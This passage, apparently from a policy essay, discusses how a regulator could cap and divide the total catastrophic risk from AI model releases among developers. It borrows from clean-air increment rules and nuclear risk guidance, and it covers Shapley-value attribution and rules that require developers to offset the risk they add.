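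A yearly limit would most hurt the leading developers and people who would have to wait longer for useful models. The regulator would also have to decide whether developers could save unused allowance. If they could, a developer that added no risk for three years under a yearly limit of 0.10 points could then add the saved 0.30 points all at once. Letting unused allowance expire would prevent this, but would encourage developers to use it while they could.

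### Dividing a total allowance

If several developers share a cap, somebody has to decide who may use the remaining room. In the invented series, that room is 0.30 percentage points, from 0.10% to 0.40%. If it is given out first come, first served, one company with six releases can use all of it, and a seventh model from a more careful company will fail.

Under clean-air rules, early applicants can use up most of the permitted increase in pollution. Stensvaag reports that EPA began by allocating these increases, called increments, to whoever applied first. He adds that EPA admitted this might not work in the long term, but the practice persisted almost everywhere. In one case, regulators approved a change with a predicted impact of 87.3 micrograms out of a permitted 91, leaving about 4% for later applicants.

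New York adopted a policy that no project should use more than 25% of a yearly increment without special clearance. For the 0.30 points in the example, this would limit each project to 0.075 points. But a company could apply for several projects, so an AI regulator would need to set the limit per company. When two states disagreed about pollution crossing their border, the EPA let neither use more than half of the increment there. A similar rule might suit two countries with competing AI industries, if they could agree on how to measure the risk.

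Equal shares would be simple, but they would give a company with a dozen users as much room as one with a billion. An auction would favour the richest companies, which are mostly the early entrants. A regulator could also reserve some room for newcomers or make every allocation expire after a few years. Companies would then have to reduce the risk from their existing models or withdraw them and give up the room. This would work for closed models, but an open-weight model would use its share permanently, so open-weight developers would lose the most.

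Overlap between models makes it harder to divide the total risk among companies. Suppose two models each create a risk of 0.10% alone and 0.10% together, because an attacker needs only one of them. If the regulator charges each company for the risk its model adds on arrival, the first company is charged for all 0.10 percentage points and the second for none. This puts early entrants at a disadvantage, whereas the usual complaint is that such rules favor them.

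One solution is to average each company's added risk over every possible order of release, a method economists call the *Shapley value*. Each company in the example would be assigned 0.05 points. The shares always add up to the total, and no company gains by releasing first. But copying a dangerous model would carry only a small penalty, since a third company with an equivalent model would be assigned about 0.033 points. The regulator would also need to know how dangerous every combination of models is, and with ten developers there are 1,023 combinations.

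### When the total is already too high

A cap is least helpful if AI risk has already passed it when the rule takes effect. Banning all new releases would leave the existing danger in place and could block a safer replacement for a dangerous model. The NRC says the operator of a nuclear plant whose risk may be considerably above 1 in 10,000 a year should focus on ways to decrease that risk. Under the clean-air rule, a state that finds an increment has been violated must revise its plan to correct the violation, normally within 60 days.

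An AI regulator could require each developer to remove more risk than its new model adds. If the total were 0.60% and the cap 0.40%, a developer whose release added 0.05 percentage points might have to remove 0.10 points elsewhere. Four such releases would bring the total down to the cap. The developer could withdraw an older model, strengthen its safeguards or pay for defences such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The regulator would have to check that the reductions were real and that the developer would not have made them anyway.

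Exemptions for small contributions would undermine the cap on the total. Stensvaag describes how EPA's draft manual excuses an applicant from a projected violation that the applicant does not significantly cause. An AI company that justifies a release by its small marginal risk, while admitting that absolute risk is too high, asks for the same exemption. If every company received it, the total could keep rising above the cap.

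Alaga and Chen's advice to prepare early matters most here, because some reductions become impossible later. If open-weight models have already pushed the total above the cap, only better defences can bring it down. Koessler and colleagues are concerned about companies that expect their competitors to be reckless, and a developer that expects others to exceed the cap similarly has less reason to leave room below it. Developers that still have room have the most to lose from preparing, since they would have to slow down before anyone could show that the limit had been reached.
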